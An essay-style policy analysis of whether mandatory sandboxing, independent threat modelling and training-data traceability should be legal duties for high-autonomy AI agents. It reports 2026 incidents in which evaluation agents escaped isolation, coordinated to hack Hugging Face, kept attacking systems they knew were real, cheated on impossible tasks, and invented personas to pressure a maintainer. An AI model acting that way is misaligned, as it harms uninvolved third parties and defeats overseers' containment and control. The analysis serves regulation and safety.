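# Mandatory sandboxing, independent threat modelling and training-data traceability as legal requirements for high-autonomy AI

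## High-autonomy AI and the three proposed requirements

Mandatory sandboxing, independent threat modelling and training-data traceability are duties that lawmakers could impose on companies developing high-autonomy AI, meaning systems that plan and act over long tasks without a person approving each step. Sandboxing uses technical controls to limit which files, machines and networks such a system can reach. In independent threat modelling, someone from outside the company works out how the system could cause harm. Training-data traceability is the ability to establish where training data came from, how the developer changed it and which model it went into. Sandboxing and threat modelling are old practices in computer security, where the program under suspicion usually follows fixed instructions. Both are harder to do for an AI agent because it chooses its own next step.

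### From model to agent

A large language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an AI agent when engineers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), and let it take many steps towards a goal. The connecting program, called a scaffold, sends the model a description of the task and a list of the tools. The model replies with an action, such as running a test. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which chooses the next action. This loop runs until the model reports that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money. Because the model retains nothing between calls, the scaffold also supplies its memory, which consists of a running transcript and files of notes that the agent writes and consults once the transcript grows too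 long.

An engineer at a mid-sized company might ask a software-engineering agent on Monday to move the firm's invoicing program to a new database and have everything working by Thursday. The agent can run any command its account permits in its terminal, download and run other people's code from a package source, and use its keys to a cloud service to start servers, copy data and spend money. The engineer reads a summary each evening and otherwise does other work. The same model may also answer questions in a chat window, where its worst output is a bad answer.

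### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They grade it by the role left to the user. Applied to the software-engineering agent, their scale looks like this:

| Level and user's role | Who plans and decides | The invoicing job at this level |
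|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user does; the agent helps on request | The agent suggests lines of code while the engineer does the move |
| 2. Collaborator | Both do, and the user can take over at any time | The agent rewrites queries while the engineer designs the tables |
| 3. Consultant | The agent does, but it seeks the user's advice and preferences | The agent drafts a plan and revises it after the engineer comments |
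| 4. Approver | The agent does, and turns to the user only for blockers and consequential actions | The agent works for days and asks before it deletes the old database |
| 5. Observer | The agent does; the user can only watch the logs or switch it off | The agent deletes the old database once its tests pass |

High-autonomy AI corresponds roughly to levels 4 and 5, and the agent in the example is at level 4. Other writers have adopted the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to classify the agents that companies build for themselves, and cites the levels of driving automation as an earlier scale that came to be a basis for both regulation and industry practice.

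Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can affect very little yet run unsupervised all day, while a far more capable agent can stop and ask before every action. Testing a model's ability therefore won't show a regulator how much freedom a customer has given it, and the customer can change that freedom with a setting. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a given set of tools in a given environment. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate.

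The line between levels 4 and 5 is less clear than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues concede that if a user can let a level-4 agent proceed with a simple approval, its risks are close to those of a level-5 agent. They also worry that users will stop paying attention and approve whatever appears, which would make approval a weak safeguard. Their view of level-5 agents provides most of the case for a sandbox. They think the risks of these agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justifiable inside a closed environment that keeps the consequences of the agent's actions from reaching the outside world.

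### How long a task agents can finish

The usual yardstick is the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of the tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs the agent on each task six times. Then it fits a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

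$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $p(t)$ is the chance that the agent succeeds, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is $h$: when $t=h$, the chance is exactly one half.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models in November 2026, adding tasks far longer than those in the original set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, the main results are that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The invoicing job falls within that range if it would take a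 person four working days.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human hours, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human hours are those of a newcomer to the project, and someone who knows the code would often need less time.

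Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. If so, the recent gains, which are all above half an hour, were the harder ones to make. However, most of the human times in METR's new task set are estimates, as Faisal notes, so the work-week figure should have wide error bars.

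Results are weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to calculate horizons on real workplace tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

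This is a poor reason to delay regulating confinement. Whether an agent has got past a technical boundary is very easy to check, because the forbidden connection either opens or it doesn't, so the higher figures are probably the relevant ones. An agent that is skilled with a terminal but has mediocre judgement about when to stop is also hardly a safer one to leave unsupervised.

### What each requirement asks of a developer

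Under a sandboxing requirement, the developer must run the agent in a technical environment that limits what it can read, change and contact, and must show that the limits hold. For the software-engineering agent, this could mean providing a copy of the invoicing code but no access to payroll, allowing packages only from a collection the company has screened, and issuing cloud keys that can start small test servers and expire on Friday. The evidence is the configuration, the logs of what the agent did and tried to do, and the results of tests in which people tried to get past the limits. The developer's security staff read this evidence first. A regulator or auditor would use it to check compliance, and investigators would want it after an accident.

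A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong, how it could happen, how likely and how harmful it would be, and what safeguards exist against it. One entry for the invoicing job might describe the agent following instructions hidden in a downloaded package and using its cloud keys to copy customer records to a stranger's server. Developers already write threat models for their own systems. Under an independence requirement, they would have to give access to the system, its documentation and some of their staff to an assessor who is free to reach unwelcome conclusions, and they would have to respond to the findings. The result is a document that ranks the routes to harm and identifies those the safeguards leave open. It goes to the regulator and to the executives who decide whether to release the system. The public might get a shortened version, because a full list of unguarded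 routes would also help attackers.

Traceability is mostly record-keeping, and it has to begin before anyone knows which records will matter. The developer must record each dataset's provenance (its origin and ownership history) and the model's lineage (the chain of processing steps, datasets and earlier models used to produce it). Lineage includes text generated by one model and used to train another. The evidence is a register of sources, together with logs of filtering, mixing and training runs. The readers of these records are more varied than those of a sandbox log. A copyright holder wants to know whether a particular book was included, while a customer may care about personal data. If the software-engineering agent habitually deleted failing tests, an investigator would search the register for training examples that rewarded such shortcuts.

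### Two meanings of "sandbox"

The word "sandbox" is used in nearly opposite ways in computer security and law. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes the computer security kind, which restricts an untrusted program's permissions and its access to resources. A regulatory sandbox is a legal programme that often gives a company some freedom, letting it try out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed.

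"Mandatory sandboxing" of high-autonomy AI means technical confinement. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement for testing products, and does not by itself confine an AI agent. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority ran an early one for financial products. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one for AI, where a company develops and tests its system under a plan agreed with the authorities. A company that keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith is exempt from fines under the Act, but remains liable for damage to others. In the United States, the SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. Regulatory sandboxes produce approvals, plans and reports, and Singh and colleagues point out that these cannot replace technical validation. A regulator could,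 however, make technical confinement a condition of entering a regulatory sandbox.

Singh and colleagues also offer a way to describe a sandbox so that an outsider can judge its evidence. They write it as

$$S=(U,E,B,C,M,I,A,R)$$

For the invoicing job, $U$ is the system under test, which here is the agent. $E$ is its environment, perhaps a copy of the program with invented customers, and $B$ is the boundary, meaning the limits on files, network and keys. $C$ covers the inputs and disturbances that testers can introduce, such as a tampered package. $M$ is the monitoring, $I$ is the means of intervening, and $A$ is the records that remain afterwards. $R$ is the residual risk with all the safeguards in place. If a company describes only $B$, a reviewer can see what it built but needs $C$ and $A$ to know what anyone tried against it.

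### How the requirements depend on one another

The threat model defines what the sandbox must withstand. Without one, the company might carefully block the agent's internet access but overlook the cloud keys, which give it another way to reach outside systems. The training-data record informs the threat model. If the record shows that the model trained on a lot of material about attacking cloud services, the assessor should assume that the agent can attack them, even if it has never done so in a test. The sandbox's log of blocked attempts may also reveal a route to harm that the assessor missed.

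A weakness in one requirement also weakens the others that depend on it. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on, and that rule applies here. A sandbox may pass every test and still support only a modest claim if the tests were based on a threat model that left out the package source.

### Kinds of legal instrument

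These duties can come from several kinds of instrument, which differ in how strongly they bind developers. A statute, such as the EU's AI Act, binds everyone within its scope and carries penalties, but legislators amend it slowly and tend to write it in general terms. A code of practice adds detail. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show compliance with the Act. A technical standard, written by a standards body, specifies procedures and tests. It is usually optional until a law or contract refers to it. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the rules that the standard covers. A voluntary commitment, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's own promise, which the company can normally rewrite.

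The same duty can appear in all of these. A statute might require "adequate confinement" of high-autonomy AI, a code might list limits on network access among the expected measures, and a standard might specify how testers should probe those limits. The software company's customers may have only its published promise that the agent cannot reach their invoices. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. As of February 2026, most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it law.

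## Why regulators might make these measures compulsory

The largest AI developers already confine their agents and invite outsiders to test them, so regulators have to decide whether to let the developers set their own standards. In 2026, agents from at least four developers got into the computer systems of organisations unconnected to the agents' tasks. These incidents are now the main evidence for making the measures compulsory, though some are also evidence against particular kinds of rule.

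### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Each agent worked on its own virtual computer without general internet access, and was not supposed to be able to contact the others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products because OpenAI wanted to find out what they could do. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

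Warning signs had been appearing since May. During a training run on 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By the end of the month, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not see the significance of this. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests.

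The agents then bypassed the controls that separated them from one another and from the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most apparently took no part, and some that found the board declined to join in after identifying the activity as unethical in their reasoning.

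None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents mentioned on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that the participating agents had usually been given impossible tasks, because the software could not be exploited in the required way. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. OpenAI mainly emphasises their attempts to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

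Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, after agents had turned back to its internal network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster. Staff connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and promised a technical report within weeks (OpenAI, 2026).

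The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. The agents had also taken over an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

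### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, a Claude model entered the real systems of outside organisations. These six runs made up three incidents. The tests were simulated break-ins that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful code that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

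The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 considered this possibility early on but dismissed it, partly because it took the year 2026 on the system clock as proof that the environment was staged. A newer research model stopped once it had concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test Irregular was running. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the fictional company Gemini was meant to attack had the same name as a real one, and that someone had left internet access open by mistake. Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google found no damage and does not regard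 the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. No agent escaped a sandbox, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it and found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

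In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent obtained public and non-public files from the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The public learned of the June breach in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Emails and texts covered in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) show delays and worries in Canberra.

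All these incidents clearly happened in tests, except the Medicare breach. It is less clear what the agent was doing in that case, so the breach is not reliable evidence of harm from ordinary use.

| Incident | Setting | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hacking test, internet blocked | July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
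| Anthropic's three incidents | Hacking tests, internet open by mistake | From April | 30 July |
| Google's three incidents | Hacking test, internet open by mistake | May | 18 September |
| AISI's incident | Hacking test, internet open on purpose | 25–28 July | August |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare | Unclear | June | September |

The number of cases somewhat overstates the evidence. The law firm Lowenstein cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, though they showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. More disclosures followed, but not all were independent. Irregular told Sabin that the same security problems lay behind the Gemini incidents and similar ones involving other developers' models. Fixing one contractor's procedures might have prevented most of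 these incidents.

The tests were also unusual because agents were told to attack something and developers had removed protections that customers' agents normally have. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a software-engineering agent would attack a stranger's server while moving an invoicing program. But they show that current agents can do this, and that some developers were wrong about whether their agents could reach the internet.

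### The argument for compulsion

The usual argument for safety regulation is that a developer may pay for only part of the damage an accident causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could prevent $5 million of expected damage by spending $2 million on better isolation, but would bear only $1 million of that damage itself. The spending is worthwhile overall, but it leaves the developer $1 million worse off and at a disadvantage to any rival that skips it. Customers and insurers might reward the careful company if they could identify it, but they can't see the relevant facts inside developers' networks. A legal duty would make every developer spend the $2 million, so doing so would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

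The incidents harmed outsiders. The maintainer in the AISI case, Hugging Face and the security company whose credentials Claude took had not agreed to take any risk. The same could happen with the invoicing job. The engineer's firm chose to use an agent and can weigh the risk, but the owner of a package that the agent tampers with has made no such choice. However, the known damage was modest, so the case for regulation depends largely on what more capable agents might do. OpenAI's failure also set back its own work considerably. The company quarantined the research model, paused some of its training and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned run.

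The evidence about competition is more mixed. OpenAI's pause came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research", which gives some indication of how pausing can set a company back when its rivals continue. Daryl Flack of the consultancy Avella Security told the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* that security can be left until afterwards if anything that slows development counts as a barrier to innovation. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. This is consistent with executives feeling unable to slow down alone.

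However, AISI sells no models and has no rivals to beat, and it still gave its agents more freedom than was wise. The failure at Irregular was a misunderstanding about a configuration. None of the published accounts describes a manager skipping a check to save time. The immediate causes were closer to ordinary carelessness, although competition may well explain why developers invest too little in containment over the years. A legal duty could help with carelessness too, because someone would have to sign a statement that the connection is closed and could be penalised if it isn't.

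Of the claims, the one about visibility has the strongest support from the incidents. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face noticed, but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. Irregular says it notified the developers in late July. By that account, Google had known about its incidents for around seven weeks when it confirmed them, and it did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* had the story. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) mentions the months of silence in its headline.

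OpenAI published far more than Google, but people still complained about missing information. Three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. When the full report appeared in August, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out what the company still hadn't disclosed.

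Relying on voluntary openness can also affect what investigators publish. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction were affected by the awareness that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

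### How far the evidence supports each requirement

The incidents support mandatory sandboxing most directly, since a working boundary would have kept agents out of the systems they reached. They also give reasonable support for independent threat modelling. OpenAI had treated its agents as separate workers and did not foresee hundreds of them pooling their discoveries. AISI had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An assessor with no stake in the original decision might have questioned either assumption. But hiring an outsider is not enough to prevent such failures, because the boundary failed in the test environments of Irregular, which was itself an outsider.

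There is less evidence for traceability. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found rising rates of complex cheating, which the training had then rewarded. OpenAI also believes that unauthorised messaging resulted from training agents to work in teams. It could look for these causes because it had kept the records. Hugging Face could not have looked for them, and the outside investigators' scope excluded the earlier incidents that occurred during training. A traceability rule would require developers to keep such records and give someone other than the developer a right to see them.

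### Objections and replies

Some people object to calling these agents "rogue". Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had instructions to break into something and false information about where they were. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such cases "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't intend. If the agents did roughly what people asked, the remedy might be clearer instructions. Anthropic suggests that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

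This reading fits the Gemini case fairly well. It does not fit Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real system and kept attacking it, or the Hugging Face incident, where agents joined the attack despite reasoning that it was outside their task. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several arguments for playing the event down, including the missing guardrails and a possibly botched test environment. It concludes that these arguments miss the point and that a misaligned AI did go rogue.

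Regulators can decide on a sandboxing rule without settling this dispute. Hugging Face's servers needed rebuilding regardless of what had motivated the agents. The case for confinement gets stronger the more the incidents look like operational failures, because inspectors can check a network connection far more easily than a model's motives. AISI concluded that good containment in its own tests should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its boundaries.

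Breaking into computers is already illegal and companies are already liable for the damage they cause, which is another objection to making these measures compulsory. Liability has an advantage over detailed rules because it leaves each developer free to find the cheapest precaution that works. Computer-crime law is less useful here because it generally applies to people who knowingly gain access without permission, and by the companies' accounts no employee meant to enter these systems. To bring a civil claim, a victim must know about the harm and be able to identify the responsible party, and most of the victims in these cases depended on the developer to tell them.

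Even an identified developer may have a defence. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. The court would then have to decide whether the developer's precautions had been good enough. Liability would work better alongside regulation here than alone, because a statutory standard for confinement would give the court a benchmark for those precautions.

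A European Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, and the Commission maintains that duties under the AI Act cover a model from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. This is a reason not to pass another law in Europe, but it is hardly an argument against compulsory measures, since the AI Act is itself compulsory. Several experts Soares interviewed doubt that the Act's powers extend as far as the Commission suggests when a model is still in testing.

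Fixed rules also go out of date. If METR's doubling rate held, the length of task that agents can finish would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year legislative process. A rule written for agents that work alone could fail to cover the danger of agents that cooperate. AISI's experience shows that voluntary judgements also go out of date, and no deadline forces anyone to review them. Legislators can put the desired result in the statute, such as keeping an agent away from every system its operator has not approved, and leave the methods to standards with fixed review dates. The drawback is that such a statute is vague. A developer can't be sure what "adequate" confinement means until a regulator or a court rules on it, and smaller companies find that uncertainty harder to bear.

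Smaller companies might also struggle to afford compliance. Much of the cost is fixed, so a company with 20 employees could face almost the same paperwork as OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI can easily afford that, but for a start-up it could equal a few engineers' salaries. The figure is a poor guide to the cost of routine reviews, because this incident was exceptionally complicated and the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read. Still, serious scrutiny of agents seems to be expensive, even without counting the investigators' pay.

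OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would welcome safety requirements for frontier developers. That could reflect real concern, the knowledge that OpenAI can absorb costs that its challengers can't, or both. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the heaviest duties only to developers of the most capable models. The software company in the invoicing example could then rent a sandbox from its supplier, which would already have had it assessed. A new company trying to build a frontier model would still have to meet the full cost before it had much revenue, so a regulator would have to decide whether the added safety is worth having fewer competitors.

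Compliance can also create false assurance. The Hugging Face incident is awkward for supporters of a sandboxing rule because OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox that failed. In June it could probably have satisfied a rule that required only evidence of testing. Misplaced confidence also made matters worse, because developers were willing to run models without their usual safeguards partly on the assumption that the environment would contain them. Anthropic concedes that such tests are safe only with appropriate containment. Certification could encourage more of this misplaced confidence.

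A better rule would require a separate system to watch for boundary failures, on the assumption that some will happen. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for, so its July monitoring might have done less well. A regulator could go further and forbid developers from removing other safeguards just because a sandbox has passed its tests. But that would make dangerous-capability tests less informative, because developers remove the safeguards to see what the model can do without them.

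## Which systems the rules would cover, and from what stage

Legislators who want to limit the heaviest duties to the most capable models need a test that a company can apply to itself, preferably before it pays to train a model. Most have chosen the amount of computing used in training, and several add a revenue test to spare small companies. None has used autonomy as its starting point, although autonomy is the reason an agent needs a sandbox.

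### Training compute

A compute threshold counts arithmetic operations. For a language model's main training run, engineers usually estimate the total as

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that it trains on. With 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, $C$ is about 10²⁶. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that is the threshold in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill on frontier models, uses it too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a tenth of that figure, 10²⁵, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

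Training compute is a popular measure because a developer knows the figure before the run starts and an inspector can check it against data-centre records. However, it is only loosely related to danger, and the relationship weakens as training methods improve. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a developer can match today's 10²⁶-operation models with half the compute and fall outside the law. Developers can also improve a model's abilities while adding little to the counted compute, either by training a small model on a large one's outputs or by running a finished model for longer on each task.

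The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. That matters for agents, because developers teach models to use tools largely through reinforcement learning. The bill handles algorithmic efficiency less well. It requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. But the official may only raise the thresholds, and better algorithms are a reason to lower them. Presumably the sponsors wanted to keep the law from covering small companies as computing gets cheaper.

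A threshold in dollars has a similar problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would cover systems trained with over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. Suppose a rented chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs about $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, so for now the two tests cover models of roughly the same size. If the price per operation halves, the same run costs $69 million and falls outside the bill, even though the model is just as dangerous.

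Suppose the company with the invoicing program gives the same cloud keys to a cheaper agent, bought from a five-person start-up instead of rented from a frontier developer. The start-up has downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are published for anyone to run, and spent $50,000 tuning it for database work. At the prices above, that buys 3.6 × 10²² operations, less than a two-thousandth of the American threshold. If the base model is above the threshold, its original developer has duties, but the start-up almost certainly has none. If the base model is below the threshold, neither company has duties. The result is similar in the EU, where the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original.

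One provision of the FRONTIER Act might apply to the start-up. An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce against the base model would by default also cover modified versions of it, whoever made them. But the order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. A start-up that had only downloaded the parameters could argue that it was acting alone.

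### Revenue and spending

California places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act has two tiers, based on a developer's revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Only very large developers must hire a licensed verifier.

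These tests keep out most start-ups, as intended. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor one to whether it could cause an accident. The tests would also keep out a lab that had raised $2 billion, spent it on a frontier model and sold nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, that lab would have to report serious incidents, and publish a report if it released the model, but it would not need a written risk framework or an annual audit, even if it were running thousands of agents on its own network.

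According to Broadband Breakfast, the Kill Switch Act would cover an operator that offers a system to others only if it earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. A newly released model has no revenue from the previous year. Unless regulators count successive versions as one system, the bill would therefore exclude the newest models when their operators have the least experience with them.

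Contractors that test models are another gap in coverage. Irregular ran the tests in which Claude and Gemini gained access to third parties' systems, but a testing company that trains no frontier model is not a "frontier developer", regardless of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act also does not count giving a model to an evaluator as deployment, so this would not trigger the public report. The developer would still have to report a serious incident involving its model, which gives it a reason to inspect the contractor's network.

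### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do seems more direct. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a bill for models with the most advanced capabilities. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block a release, subject to challenge in court. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models.

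The systems that count as "most advanced" will change over time. If the length of task that agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then in a year today's frontier models will manage tasks only about a tenth as long as the leading models can, but they will be just as able to misuse a set of cloud keys. A fixed threshold, such as a time horizon of eight hours, would not shift in this way and might also cover the start-up's agent, if its base model was good enough.

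A fixed threshold on test scores would apply too late to cover training, because a finished model cannot be tested before it exists. OpenAI's agents were already leaving notes for one another during a training run in May, when a duty that depended on the finished model's scores would not yet have applied. Scores also depend on the scaffold and on how hard the tester tries, so a developer could try to stay under the threshold by testing with a poor scaffold.

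The EU uses both approaches. The AI Act presumes that models above a compute threshold pose systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. This is probably the closest any of the laws comes to regulating high-autonomy AI as such. But the designation applies to the model, so it would not by itself cover a customer who gives an ordinary model too many permissions.

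### Autonomy itself

A statute could instead cover any AI agent that can run commands it chooses, holds keys that let it change systems or spend money, and works for more than an hour between human checks. This would include both versions of the invoicing agent, but not the same model in a chat window.

The threshold of one hour without human approval is the weak part of the rule. Agents work faster than people, so an hour may contain a day's work, and a company could avoid the rule by having someone click "approve" every 59 minutes. Permissions are harder to fake, because the cloud provider has a record of whether, for example, a key can delete the customer database. But a rule based on permissions would cover more businesses than a regulator could inspect, and most of them run agents that will never do more harm than breaking a software build.

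Dividing the duties looks more workable. Developers that meet a compute or capability test would take on the expensive duties, such as outside threat modelling, and whoever runs an agent with powerful keys would have to confine it. The FRONTIER Act would leave some room for this. Its July text bars states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas but lets them regulate the businesses that use AI systems. A state could therefore require the invoicing company to restrict its agent's keys, as long as the rule put no duties on the model's developer.

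### When the duties begin

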